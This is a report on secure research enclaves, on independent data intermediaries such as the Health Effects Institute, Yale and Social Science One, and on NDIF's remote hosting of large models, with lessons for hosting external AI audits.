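At ICPSR, the sociologist's approval covers one project. Britain accredits the researcher separately from the project, so an experienced researcher doesn't have to start over each time. The accreditation route depends on the data, according to the UK Data Service's *Apply to access controlled data in SecureLab*. Data from ONS generally come under the Digital Economy Act 2017, while the large academic surveys come under data protection law and have their own form of accreditation.

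To use the academic surveys, applicants need a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience, according to the UK Data Service's *Apply to access non-ONS controlled data*. Everyone also takes Safe Researcher Training, a half-day online course on the law, the penalties and how to make results safe, and then sits an exam. The Smart Energy Research Lab, which shares its data through SecureLab, advises applicants to allow four weeks for the training, exam and accreditation (SERL (2025)). Full accreditation under the Act lasts five years and provisional accreditation lasts one, according to ADR UK, a programme that opens government records to researchers.

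SecureLab's staff examine the project itself more closely than ICPSR's do. They check that it will benefit the public, that the data can answer its research question and, where necessary, that its ethics and methods are sound. The project then goes to the data owner, who usually approves it but may send questions back.

Projects under the Act also need accreditation. ONS (2026) describes the process for its own enclave, the Secure Research Service. After staff and data owners have approved a project, the UK Statistics Authority accredits it on behalf of the Research Accreditation Panel, an official body. The panel may review riskier projects itself. With this many people involved, an applicant may get questions from several reviewers at different stages, and an application that seemed finished can be sent back. The Authority publishes a record of the projects it accredits, but outsiders can't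 see from it which projects were turned down.

SecureLab refuses all changes to its user agreement. This spares applicants the months of negotiation that ICPSR allows, but it excludes universities that can't accept the terms. Finding the right person to sign can still be difficult. The UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab* (2023) ruled out heads of department in most cases, but the current application page lists them as suitable.

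The desktop works much like ICPSR's, except that researchers must use a computer belonging to an approved institution. Those with permission to work from home connect through their office computer. SecureLab records everything researchers do. Its staff install add-on packages from official collections. For anything else, they ask to see the source and decide whether the project needs it (UK Data Service, 2024).

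Two trained staff members check every result before release. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) limits release to results that are ready for publication or a formal presentation, which reduces repeated requests. But a team could write a whole paper inside SecureLab and then have its results fail the check, so the guide recommends asking for advice early.

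For less sensitive data, which researchers keep on their own computers, the guide sets a minimum of three people per cell and recommends 10 when several tables come from the same source. Some studies require 30. For SecureLab, the guide gives no single number and refers researchers to their training and a separate handbook. When a project ends, SecureLab keeps the code and deletes the other files. This is sensible for any host, because someone can later use the code to check how the researchers got their result.

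ONS also forbids researchers to bring machine-learning models into its enclave or take them out, though they can use machine learning to produce tables, charts or reports. The ban is a crude way to address UK Biobank's concern about models that contain patient records, but it means reviewers don't have to inspect model weights.

### NORC and its clients' rules

NORC runs enclaves for many clients, and what researchers must do depends largely on the client. For NCSES's surveys of scientists, a university or other organisation must apply on the researcher's behalf and send a signed licence, a list of the data needed, a research plan, a security plan and sworn promises not to disclose anything (NCSES). Researchers apply through a website shared by 13 US statistical agencies and three smaller units, which use standard review criteria, according to NCSES's *SAP Applicant User Guide*.

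Every year, each user must repeat the training in confidentiality law and sign a personal data agreement and the enclave's rules of use (NCSES). Users who forget can lose access, and may at first mistake this for a technical fault. NORC used to have one person answering help requests by email, but now has a help desk that users reach by clicking a button (NORC). One of its data scientists hopes to add the specialised processors that large language models need.

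Some data owners want their own disclosure review in addition to the enclave's. The US Department of Agriculture kept food data at NORC from 2006 to 2024, including retail sales records from a commercial supplier (NORC). Under an agreement for that supplier's data, researchers had to send the company every paper and presentation and allow about two weeks for its review (USDA). The company was supposed to look only for disclosure risks, but it saw every finding before the public did.

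### When researchers still have to travel

Researchers still have to visit a locked room to use some data. For studies that ICPSR considers too sensitive for its virtual enclave, they have to travel to Ann Arbor at their own expense. They can't bring a laptop, the computer's USB ports are disabled, and they must arrange any unusual software in advance.

In Britain, the UK Data Service has a Safe Room in Colchester, and some other institutions have small secure booths called SafePods. According to ONS's *Service updates*, each dataset has one of four access levels, from safe room only to access from home. A project takes the level of its most restricted dataset. Adding one sensitive dataset can therefore move a whole project from home to a safe room, which is a good reason to leave out data the project doesn't need.

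Researchers outside Britain can't log in to SecureLab from their offices, but for some studies they can use a partner's safe room abroad. Visitors to Colchester can likewise book a session on French or German data services (UK Data Service's *Access levels and conditions*).

ICPSR's *Access Mechanisms* describes an online system, available for some studies, that runs a limited range of analyses without showing researchers the individual records. The system is less flexible than a virtual desktop or a secure room, but it leaves less data for anyone to steal.

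### Waiting times, refusals and breaches

Hosts publish more about waiting times than about anything else that would help someone judge their performance.

| Stage | Host | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an application | ICPSR, population archive | About a week |
| Approving an application | ICPSR, addiction archive | 2 to 4 weeks |
| From complete application to access | SecureLab | 3 to 4 months |
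| Approving a project | ONS | Median of 50 working days |
| Setting up an approved project | ONS | Median of 17 working days |
| Reviewing results | ICPSR, addiction archive | Target of 10 business days per request |
| Reviewing results | Health and Retirement Study | About 5 business days per 50 pages |
| Reviewing results | ONS | Median of 5 working days over a year |

Only the ONS figures, which cover the year to September 2026, are measurements. The others are targets or estimates, and most assume that the applicant makes no serious mistakes. ONS isn't a fully neutral host, because it runs its enclave for its own data as well as other people's, but it works under the same Act as SecureLab.

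Between July and September 2026, the median time ONS took to review results rose to 11 working days, which ONS blamed on a shortage of resources in the team. A delay like this is easy to miss in an annual average, so an owner choosing a host should ask for the latest quarter's figures. Applicants cause some of the delay in project approval. ONS took 56 working days on average to approve a project, and for 21 of those the application was with the researchers.

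The UK Data Service's *What happens next* gives SecureLab's estimated wait as three or four months, up from about three in 2023. NORC advertises how many users it has, but not how long they wait (NORC).

These times would be far too long for testing a new AI model. If outside evaluators have 20 business days, one round of review at ICPSR's target speed would take half of them, and SecureLab's admission process would take longer than the test. A host for AI models would have to accredit evaluators and sign contracts with their employers before a model arrived. Britain's five-year accreditation is a useful precedent, as long as approving each project doesn't take another three months.

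There is less evidence on refusals. The UK Data Service says that data owners usually approve applications but gives no percentage. Most of ICPSR's first-round rejections are requests for corrections, so they are weak evidence of how many projects are never admitted. A refusal rate would also leave out people who chose another topic after seeing the list of forms.

Known breaches are even harder to count. Akmon and Jekielek, who worked with ICPSR's restricted-use data, said in 2019 that violations by enclave users were rare, but gave no number. About 1,670 of ICPSR's more than 10,000 collections then had some restriction, so even a low rate of violations might have produced a few cases. UK Biobank's failures are much better documented, partly because they became public. Other hosts may have had breaches that they haven't disclosed.

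Sanctions are easier to describe than to evaluate. In the UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026), penalties start with retraining and suspensions of four, six or 12 months. Someone who shares SecureLab data with an unauthorised person can lose access to the Economic and Social Research Council's data services and funding for life. Their university can lose both for five years, which gives it a strong reason to supervise its staff. Disclosing personal information from ONS can also lead to up to two years in prison. People who report their own accidents are treated more leniently, which matters because a host may otherwise never learn that someone wrote down or photographed data.

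The policy has no figures on how often the UK Data Service has used any of these penalties, so it doesn't show whether they deter people. The service's director can hear appeals and can reduce, remove or increase a penalty, but not one that the data's owner imposed. If a company owned the data and penalised a researcher who had upset it, the researcher would need some other protection.

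## Keeping the host independent of the company whose asset it holds

An owner whose product or reputation depends on the findings may pressure the host as well as the researchers. Such owners have still let outsiders examine their data several times since the late 1990s. In two disputes about health, the intermediary kept the owner out of the important decisions. Intermediaries that worked with Facebook (now Meta) only partly succeeded in doing this.

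### The air-pollution reanalysis

In 1993, researchers at Harvard reported that people in the most polluted of six American cities died at a rate 26 per cent higher than people in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other risks. They had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Two years later, a study of about 552,000 adults enrolled by the American Cancer Society found a 17 per cent difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both studies in 1997 when it set new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but its researchers also had a stake in whether anyone found a mistake.

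Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange a reanalysis. The institute gets about half of its core funding from the EPA and half from companies that make vehicles and engines. Both sides of the dispute were therefore funding the institute, and it could have lost the support of one side by publishing a report slanted towards the other.

The institute appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Harvard and the Cancer Society gave this team access to the records without publishing them. The owners kept their data, but the institute decided who could use it. The institute also had a separate panel review the team's report, which it published in July 2000.

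The team first compared a sample of the computer records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then reran the original calculations. It found some coding errors and some people the researchers had wrongly left out, but correcting them hardly changed the results. The difference in death rates was 28 per cent in the six cities and 18 per cent in the Cancer Society study. The team could not audit the Cancer Society study's air-quality data, so it built a new set.

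The team then tried other statistical models. The link between fine particles and deaths held in most of them, and was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, the link weakened when the model included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. Critics of the EPA could use that result, which is some evidence that the team had not set out to defend the original studies.

The reanalysis settled whether the researchers had done their calculations correctly, but the political argument continued. In 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data, because its chairman wanted other people to be able to check them too. The institute had given only one team access, and only once, so people who distrusted that team still could not have the data checked by anyone else.

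### Medtronic's trials of a bone-growth product

Medtronic, a medical device company, sells a protein called rhBMP-2 that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it to join vertebrae, often in place of bone from the patient's hip. In June 2011, *The Spine Journal* published a set of articles arguing that trials funded by Medtronic had greatly understated the product's harms. Many of the doctors who reported those trials had financial ties to the company.

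That August, Medtronic agreed to give Yale University $2.5 million and the patient-level data from its trials. Yale took custody of the data and commissioned reviews from the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University, whose teams worked separately. Medtronic paid for the work, but Yale chose the reviewers, and the company could not stop them from publishing.

Both reviews appeared in June 2013, and both were unfavourable to Medtronic. The York team found that the product raised the rate of successful fusion by about 12 per cent but reduced pain by too little for patients to notice. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage over a bone graft. It also concluded that the early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms, partly by reporting results selectively.

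The teams differed more on cancer. Oregon estimated that patients who received the product were 3.45 times as likely to have cancer after two years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.98 to 6.00. York's estimate was 1.98 times, with an interval from 0.86 to 4.54, which includes no increase. Few patients in either group had cancer, so choices about which trials and cases to count made a large difference. Someone who read only one review might have thought the risk was established or uncertain, depending on which team wrote it. A second team costs more, but it lets readers see how much a result depends on who did the analysis.

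Yale later let other researchers apply for the data, which the Health Effects Institute had not done, but Yale still had to trust Medtronic to hand over everything. Both intermediaries also had the advantage of working with finished studies, so no owner could alter what the researchers were studying while they worked.

### Social Science One

Facebook's records change every second, and only Facebook has all of them. In 2018, newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an academic's app. Soon afterward, in April, professors Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to act as an intermediary between the company and researchers.

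The people who know what data a company has are usually insiders, who aren't free to publish. King and Persily's plan therefore divided the work between two groups. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see what data Facebook had and decide which to request, but would give up the right to publish from what they saw. Other researchers would apply to use the data and could publish without Facebook's approval. Charitable foundations would pay for the research.

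The plan had no remedy for late delivery. Researchers who joined waited almost two years for data, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). Facebook said it was working out how to protect users' privacy, and eventually added random noise to the figures so that nobody could identify individuals. Privacy was a real concern after Cambridge Analytica, but the same paper reports that Facebook gave private companies less restricted data for free while citing privacy as a reason to restrict researchers. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The main dataset, covering about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, arrived in February 2020.

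In 2021, data that Facebook had given to researchers turned out to be wrong. The company had told them that everyone was included, but it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not work out. Some researchers had by then spent more than a year on the data, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* points out that they had nothing to check the figures against. The mistake came to light after Facebook published a separate report on popular posts and Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, noticed that the numbers didn't match. Engadget's *Meta’s Content Library provides researchers with digital ‘clean room’ for data access* cites the episode as a reason for scepticism about Meta's later research tools.

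Nothing suggests that Facebook left the users out on purpose, and a neutral host might not have caught the error, since it would have received the same incomplete file. Social Science One controlled only part of admission, while Facebook prepared the data and kept custody of it. Social Science One takes applications for the dataset, but successful applicants must then complete onboarding with the company, according to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue*.

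### The 2020 election studies

Meta's next project went further by letting academics design experiments on its users. King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead it (Annenberg School for Communication, *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*). Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics (ICPSR, *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*, 2023). The team planned 17 papers on how Facebook and Instagram affected American voters in 2020.

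One of those papers shows how the partners divided the work. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or political knowledge. Meta paid the costs and processed the raw platform data with code that the academics reviewed, while NORC surveyed the participants. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication of any result.

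The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat in on about 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said the research was rigorous and trustworthy but the project, which he called "independence by permission", was not a model for others. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. Wagner's account supports much of that claim, since the academics took no money from Meta, hired their own press team, and had an agreement that kept results from Meta's executives until a few weeks before publication.

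Needing Meta's permission also constrained the academics in less visible ways. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new features to test. They never had the raw data on their own computers. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One group of academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta declined. After *Science* accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the company could have provided some kind of network data, as it was doing for another paper. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

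Meta also influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. Headlines about the first four papers, published in July 2023, mostly suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Wagner thought that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed more than the papers did, and *Science* objected to his interpretation. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

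A more serious problem emerged a year later. In one experiment, Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues had switched some Facebook users from the usual feed, which is ordered by an algorithm, to one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm seemed to reduce users' exposure to misinformation.

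But Meta changed the usual feed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the comparison group's feed was different partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, some of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible. They calculated from Social Science One's web-address data that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. Meta reversed the changes in March 2021, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that still considers the experiment well designed.

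The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods only partly overlap, so subtracting 24 from 40.9 would not give the algorithm's normal effect. Bagchi and colleagues say the changes may account for a considerable part of the difference, which seems fair. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report the 63 changes. Newspapers had covered some of them, but the public still doesn't know exactly when most of them happened or what they did.

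Meta did not have to register changes to its feed, although the academics had registered their plans in advance. Their right to publish whatever they found could not protect them from such changes, and they ended up with an accurate measurement of a product that existed for a few months.

### The Meta Content Library

The Meta Content Library is a collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and, more recently, Threads. It includes each post's view count but no private messages. Researchers can search it through a web page or write programs that query it through an API, which is more useful for large studies.

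Meta gave ICPSR a large role when it opened the library to applicants in November 2023. Clegg (2023), in *New Tools to Support Independent Research*, called the partnership the first of its kind. Every application went through ICPSR, which also ran the enclave where researchers used the API and reviewed the results they wanted to take out (ICPSR). Meta ran the web page and did not ask to see papers before publication if they used only the library's data (Meta's *Get access*). Formally, ICPSR was close to a neutral host, but it did not have a fixed copy of the posts. The API drew on the same constantly updated database as the web page, so ICPSR could offer only what Meta continued to supply.

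A researcher interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) remembered waiting several weeks, perhaps a few months, while lawyers at his university and at Meta dealt with the agreement.

In August 2025, researchers began to receive offers to use the API in a second place, Meta's own Secure Research Environment. Teams already at ICPSR had until 15 September to say if they wanted to move, according to SOMAR's *FAQ*. They could take up to 330 gigabytes of files with them and would gain access in November. Those who missed the deadline could still switch later, but their results would first have to pass ICPSR's normal review. Each team had to choose one environment for all its projects.

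Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares the two.

| Feature | ICPSR's enclave | Meta's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole library | The whole library |
| Workspace | A virtual desktop | Notebooks in a web browser |
| Languages | R, Python and Stata | R, Python and Stata |
| Ready-made machine-learning models | Staff add them on request after a security check | Researchers download approved models themselves |
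| Bringing in code | Staff check files before uploading them | Researchers paste it in |
| Taking out results | Staff review all material and can approve tables and statistics | Software releases code, graphs and images automatically, but not tables or summary statistics |
| Posts removed from the library | Researchers delete their copies every 180 days and certify that they have done so | Meta clears notebook outputs and local files on the first of each month |
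| Teamwork | One shared enclave with a private folder for each person | A shared folder, with a separate notebook system for each person |
| Cost | A monthly charge, from March 2026 | Free |

Meta's environment has advantages for everyday work, since a researcher can fetch a model or paste in a script without emailing anyone. The monthly clearing is a nuisance, but it protects people who have deleted a post and don't expect a copy to remain on a researcher's machine. Projects on what EU law calls systemic risks are exempt from the deletion rules in both environments.

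The ban on exporting tables is a bigger drawback, since most social science papers contain at least one. Meta planned to add a review for such material in late 2025, then postponed it to early 2026. A team writing a critical paper about Meta may also not want its drafts on Meta's system, since whoever runs a computing environment can usually see what happens on it. That team can still pay to use ICPSR's enclave, which is more independent but more expensive.

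Meta then changed how researchers are admitted, moving all applications to its own website on 8 December 2025 (SOMAR, 2026). ICPSR's social media archive, SOMAR, no longer manages or reviews applications. It only trains and sets up researchers who have Meta's approval and choose SOMAR's enclave (SOMAR). The reviewer is now the Secure Data Access Centre (CASD), a French organisation that gives researchers secure access to detailed data about individuals. CASD had already hosted data for Meta in two pilot projects, one with Facebook data and a larger one with Instagram data for up to seven research teams (CASD).

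Meta says it moved the applications to make applying simpler (Meta). CASD's *New project with Meta* lists faster processing and independent assessment as aims. Researchers may save time because they can now accept standard terms online, and their university signs a separate agreement only if it wants one. Even so, a successful applicant should expect to wait four to six weeks, based on published estimates of two to three weeks for CASD to review an application and another two to three for Meta to process it.

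It isn't clear what Meta does in its own two or three weeks. Meta calls this step "processing" in its instructions to applicants, but also calls it a "Meta review" in the table of application statuses (Meta). The step may involve only checking identities and creating accounts. However, applicants hear the outcome from Meta rather than CASD, so someone whom CASD approved but Meta refused might not know which of them was responsible.

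The contract is clearer. Its terms, which Meta updated on the same day, let Meta authorise each research purpose "in its sole discretion". Researchers own their results and may publish them, and Meta asks only for notice. But they may not use the data "for benchmarking purposes", which could cover some comparisons with rival platforms. The terms also define confidential information to include everything technical or non-technical about Meta's products. Meta would have trouble using that definition against an ordinary paper, because the terms let researchers publish findings from the library, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against testing it. In a contract for an AI audit, the same benchmarking clause would forbid the audit, because benchmarking is much of the work.

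Meta has not taken back the data from the 2020 election studies. Researchers still apply to SOMAR for these data and can use them only in ICPSR's enclave (SOMAR). ICPSR holds the data as a finished set of files. The contrast suggests that a host is in a stronger position when it keeps a fixed copy than when it provides access to the owner's live system.

### Tests of independence

In all of these arrangements, the host's independence is better judged by what the asset's owner could do if it disliked the way the research was going than by whether the owner called the host independent.

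| Case | Could the owner cut off supply? | Could it change the asset unseen? | Could it refuse an applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-pollution reanalysis | Yes, by ending its cooperation, at a high cost to its reputation | Hardly, because auditors checked old paper records | No |
| Medtronic's trials | Not once Yale had the files | No, but it could have left something out | No |
| Social Science One | Yes | Yes | Possibly, during onboarding |
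| 2020 election studies | Yes, while the research was under way | Yes | Partly, because it chose the two leaders |
| Content Library, 2023 | Yes | Yes | ICPSR reviewed every application |
| Content Library, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Apparently, after CASD's review |

Supply is the easiest of these to check, because the terms are usually in the contract. Meta may end a researcher's access to the library at any time, for any reason or none, and may ask for the data to be deleted. A company can also shut down a service for everybody. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was lead author of a report for a British taskforce, which found that researchers still face significant barriers to getting the data they need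 (Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). A company can also stop supplying new data without announcing it. By September 2024, Facebook had not updated the web-address dataset for about two years.

A fixed end date is better than a right to stop at will, but it still causes problems. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, linked 1,846 people who took part in 2020 to their Facebook activity, with their consent. It gave each person a code number, so Meta could supply the activity without seeing anyone's survey answers. The *Codebook for ANES 2020 Social Media Study Restricted-Use Facebook Supplemental Data* (2023) warns that the project's agreement with Meta to use the Facebook data expires by January 2031, and that the project may then have to remove the data. After that, people may be unable to check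 findings based on the data.

Companies have reasons for keeping these powers. They are answerable for their users' privacy, and Facebook had already seen an academic pass data to a political consultancy. Company representatives also told the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) that supporting outside researchers takes staff time for as long as a dataset is in use. These are good arguments for limiting how long the company must provide support, but not for letting it end a project for no reason.

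A host can't rule out unseen changes by guarding its copy carefully. Outsiders found both the missing users in 2021 and the effect of the feed changes by comparing one source with another. When the owner supplies the only source, researchers can't make such comparisons and have to place a good deal of trust in the owner. Meta offers the library's data "as is", without promising that they are complete, and other researchers have found gaps in the accounts and types of content it covers, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). Some errors can't be repaired because Meta, according to the American National Election Studies codebook, has retired the internal table from which it drew some of the files.

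An AI developer could alter its product during an audit, as Meta altered the feed, and a hash of the deposited weights would not reveal the change. The developer should have to keep a dated log of product changes throughout the audit and give it to the host. Evaluators should also send the public product some of the questions they send the deposited model, so that they don't have to rely on the log alone.

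A company that dislikes a project can usually refuse it on other grounds. *Post-Post-API Age* reports that X turned down a researcher in Europe, saying his application was incomplete or lacked detail, although he had used earlier versions of its API for similar work. He had applied under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. A legal right to the data is therefore more useful if someone other than the company decides who qualifies.

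Who appoints the reviewer also matters. Meta was able to replace ICPSR with CASD, and CASD presumably knows that it could be replaced too. No evidence suggests that Meta made the change because of ICPSR's decisions, and CASD may be just as fair. An audit host could still avoid this risk by giving its reviewer a fixed term that the company can't cut short. It could also publish how many applicants the company turned away after the reviewer approved them, a figure Meta doesn't publish for the Content Library.

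## Hosting a large model for experiments on its internals

The largest open-weight models need at least 50 times the memory of a desktop in ICPSR's virtual enclave. Researchers who want to study a model's internals also need software that can access the computation while it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides both the memory and the software. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops NDIF with a grant from the US National Science Foundation. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the models run on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

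NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect. But its users already experiment on models without downloading them, as evaluators of a closed model would have to.

### How much memory a model needs

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At the usual precision of two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes. The graphics processors that run AI models commonly have 80 or 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the host has to divide the weights among several of them.

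| Number of weights | Size at two bytes each | 80 GB processors | 141 GB processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 15 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing and for its activations, and experiments that use gradients need even more. A 70-billion-weight model would leave one gigabyte free on a 141-gigabyte processor, so in practice it needs two processors. A machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640 gigabytes in total, which is too little to hold Llama 3.1 405B, so the host would have to link two machines.

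A host can halve these figures by rounding each weight to one byte. That may be fine for general research, but in an audit the evaluators would be testing a slightly different model from the one the developer runs at full precision. The audit report should therefore state the precision used.

Few academics have this much hardware, so they tend to study smaller models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25 per cent. In 2019 and 2020 the typical published model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model researchers studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. These numbers are rough because the papers all came from the reference list of one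 earlier survey and some of the scores are estimates. Some researchers may also prefer small models because they are easier to understand.

### Writing an experiment

Researchers used to add their experiments to the code that ran the model, so they needed the weights on a machine they controlled. NDIF's programming library, NNsight, separates the experiment from that code, so researchers write only the experiment and NDIF runs the model.

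Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that changes three "neurons", individual numbers inside a layer. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the altered model continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". The code below adapts their experiment to the version of NNsight released in November 2026 and reads the three numbers before changing them.

```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

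CONFIG.set_default_api_key("your key from NDIF")
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
part = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    before = part.input[0, -1, neurons].clone().save()   # read
    part.input[0, -1, neurons] = 10                      # change
    word = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()  # next word

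print(before, model.tokenizer.decode(word))
```

The line that starts with `model =` fetches an outline of the model, with the name and dimensions of each part, but not the weights, so the script works on an ordinary laptop. The setting `remote=True` makes the indented lines run on NDIF's server. The first indented line copies the three numbers, the second sets them all to 10, and the third finds the most likely next word after the change.

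The researcher gets back only the values marked `.save()`, which in this case are the three original numbers and a code for the predicted word. The model's eight billion weights stay in Illinois.

If the researcher removes `remote=True`, the same code runs on her own computer, provided the model fits. So she can develop a method on a small model and then run it remotely on a large one. This would help evaluators with only 20 business days, because they could write and test most of their experiments on an open-weight model before the closed one became available.

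### From the laptop to the server

In NNsight's original design, the library turned the indented lines into an intervention graph, which describes the experiment's operations and where they connect to the model. The model's own computation is also a graph, in which operations take in values and produce new ones. There are two kinds of connection:

- A getter takes a value from the model and gives it to an operation in the experiment.
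- A setter takes a value from the experiment and gives it to an operation in the model.

A getter passes one of the model's values to an operation in the experiment, and a setter passes one of the experiment's values to an operation in the model. In the example, a getter reads the input to one part of layer 16, the experiment changes three numbers in it, and a setter puts the result back. The combined graph can't contain a loop. For instance, a researcher can't use the output of layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 16.

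Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. NNsight writes the graph as text and sends it to NDIF's front-end server, which puts it in a queue.
2. NDIF passes the request to the right model, which is already in memory. If several processors share the model, each gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
3. The model processes the prompt, and the experiment's operations run at the points where they connect to it. If a value is spread across several processors, NDIF assembles it for the experiment and then divides it up again.
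4. NDIF stores the saved values and notifies the laptop, which downloads them.

According to the guide to NNsight for AI agents, the server sends the researcher the saved values and also anything the experiment prints while it runs, as log messages. These messages are useful for finding mistakes, but a host that checked only the saved values would miss them.

NNsight has since replaced the graph. In June 2025 NDIF (2025) announced version 0.5, which lets researchers run any code inside the indented block. The library now extracts that code, compiles it and runs it alongside the model, pausing it whenever it needs a value the model hasn't produced yet. Researchers write much the same code as before and still get back only what they save or print.

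The change matters more for security. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted NDIF with Garçon, a tool that Anthropic built for its own researchers. Garçon lets users run arbitrary code, which according to the paper makes it unsafe for them to share one copy of a model. NNsight now accepts general code too, so that contrast and the argument about graphs no longer show that it is safer. A server can confine such code in other ways, for example by allowing only approved functions, but anyone planning to put closed weights behind NNsight should test the barriers in the current version.

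### Sharing one loaded model

Ten research groups that each ran their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 110 processors with 80 gigabytes each, but they would need only 11 if they shared one copy. Sharing works because many experiments are short, and some take a fraction of a second. On a traditional supercomputer, a researcher gets exclusive use of a machine, so she has to load the model first, and the processors sit idle while she thinks about her results.

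The saving depends on researchers not all needing the model at once. When they do, their requests wait in a queue. NNsight lets researchers group several runs into one request, so they queue only once, and each run can use values from the one before without those values leaving the server.

A shared host also has to stop one person's changes from affecting the next person's results. NNsight applies changes only to the current run, so the three neurons in the example above stay unchanged for everyone else. Users who work with the weights get a copy and can't alter the originals. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, the server also handled one request at a time, although they planned to combine several users' requests in a single run.

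Model providers have some control over who can use their models on NDIF. NNsight fetches a model's outline from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and can restrict downloads, so anyone the provider has refused there can't use the model on NDIF either. But the provider doesn't see or approve users' projects.

These measures protect the shared model from damage but not from theft. A host for closed models would have to block requests for both the secret weights and any copies of them, since a copy is as sensitive as the original.

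NNsight lets researchers train a small add-on to a model on the server and download it. A host that required all fine-tuned copies to stay in the enclave would have to forbid such downloads or make an exception. An exception may be reasonable, since the add-on is far smaller than the model and can't run without it, but a reviewer would still have to consider what the add-on reveals about the model's weights.

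### What the performance tests measured

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used activation patching to compare NDIF with a machine reserved for one user. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to find where the model holds a piece of information. For example, the model normally completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". When they replaced some of the activations from that run with those from a prompt about the Colosseum, the model answered "Rome".

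The tests used a batch of 32 prompts, several sizes of OPT (an older family of open-weight models) and two Llama models. The table gives some of the average times in seconds.

| Model | Set-up, reserved machine | Set-up, NDIF | Run, reserved machine | Run, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 | 0.4 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
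| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 | 0.7 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

The paper concludes that remote execution is faster for models with at least three billion weights, but this holds only if the comparison includes the time spent loading the model. Once the model was in memory, NDIF was slower at every size because the request and the results had to travel over a network. For the 66-billion-weight model, a researcher with her own machine would have made up the loading time after about 28 runs. NDIF's main advantage is therefore that researchers don't need their own machine to run the model.

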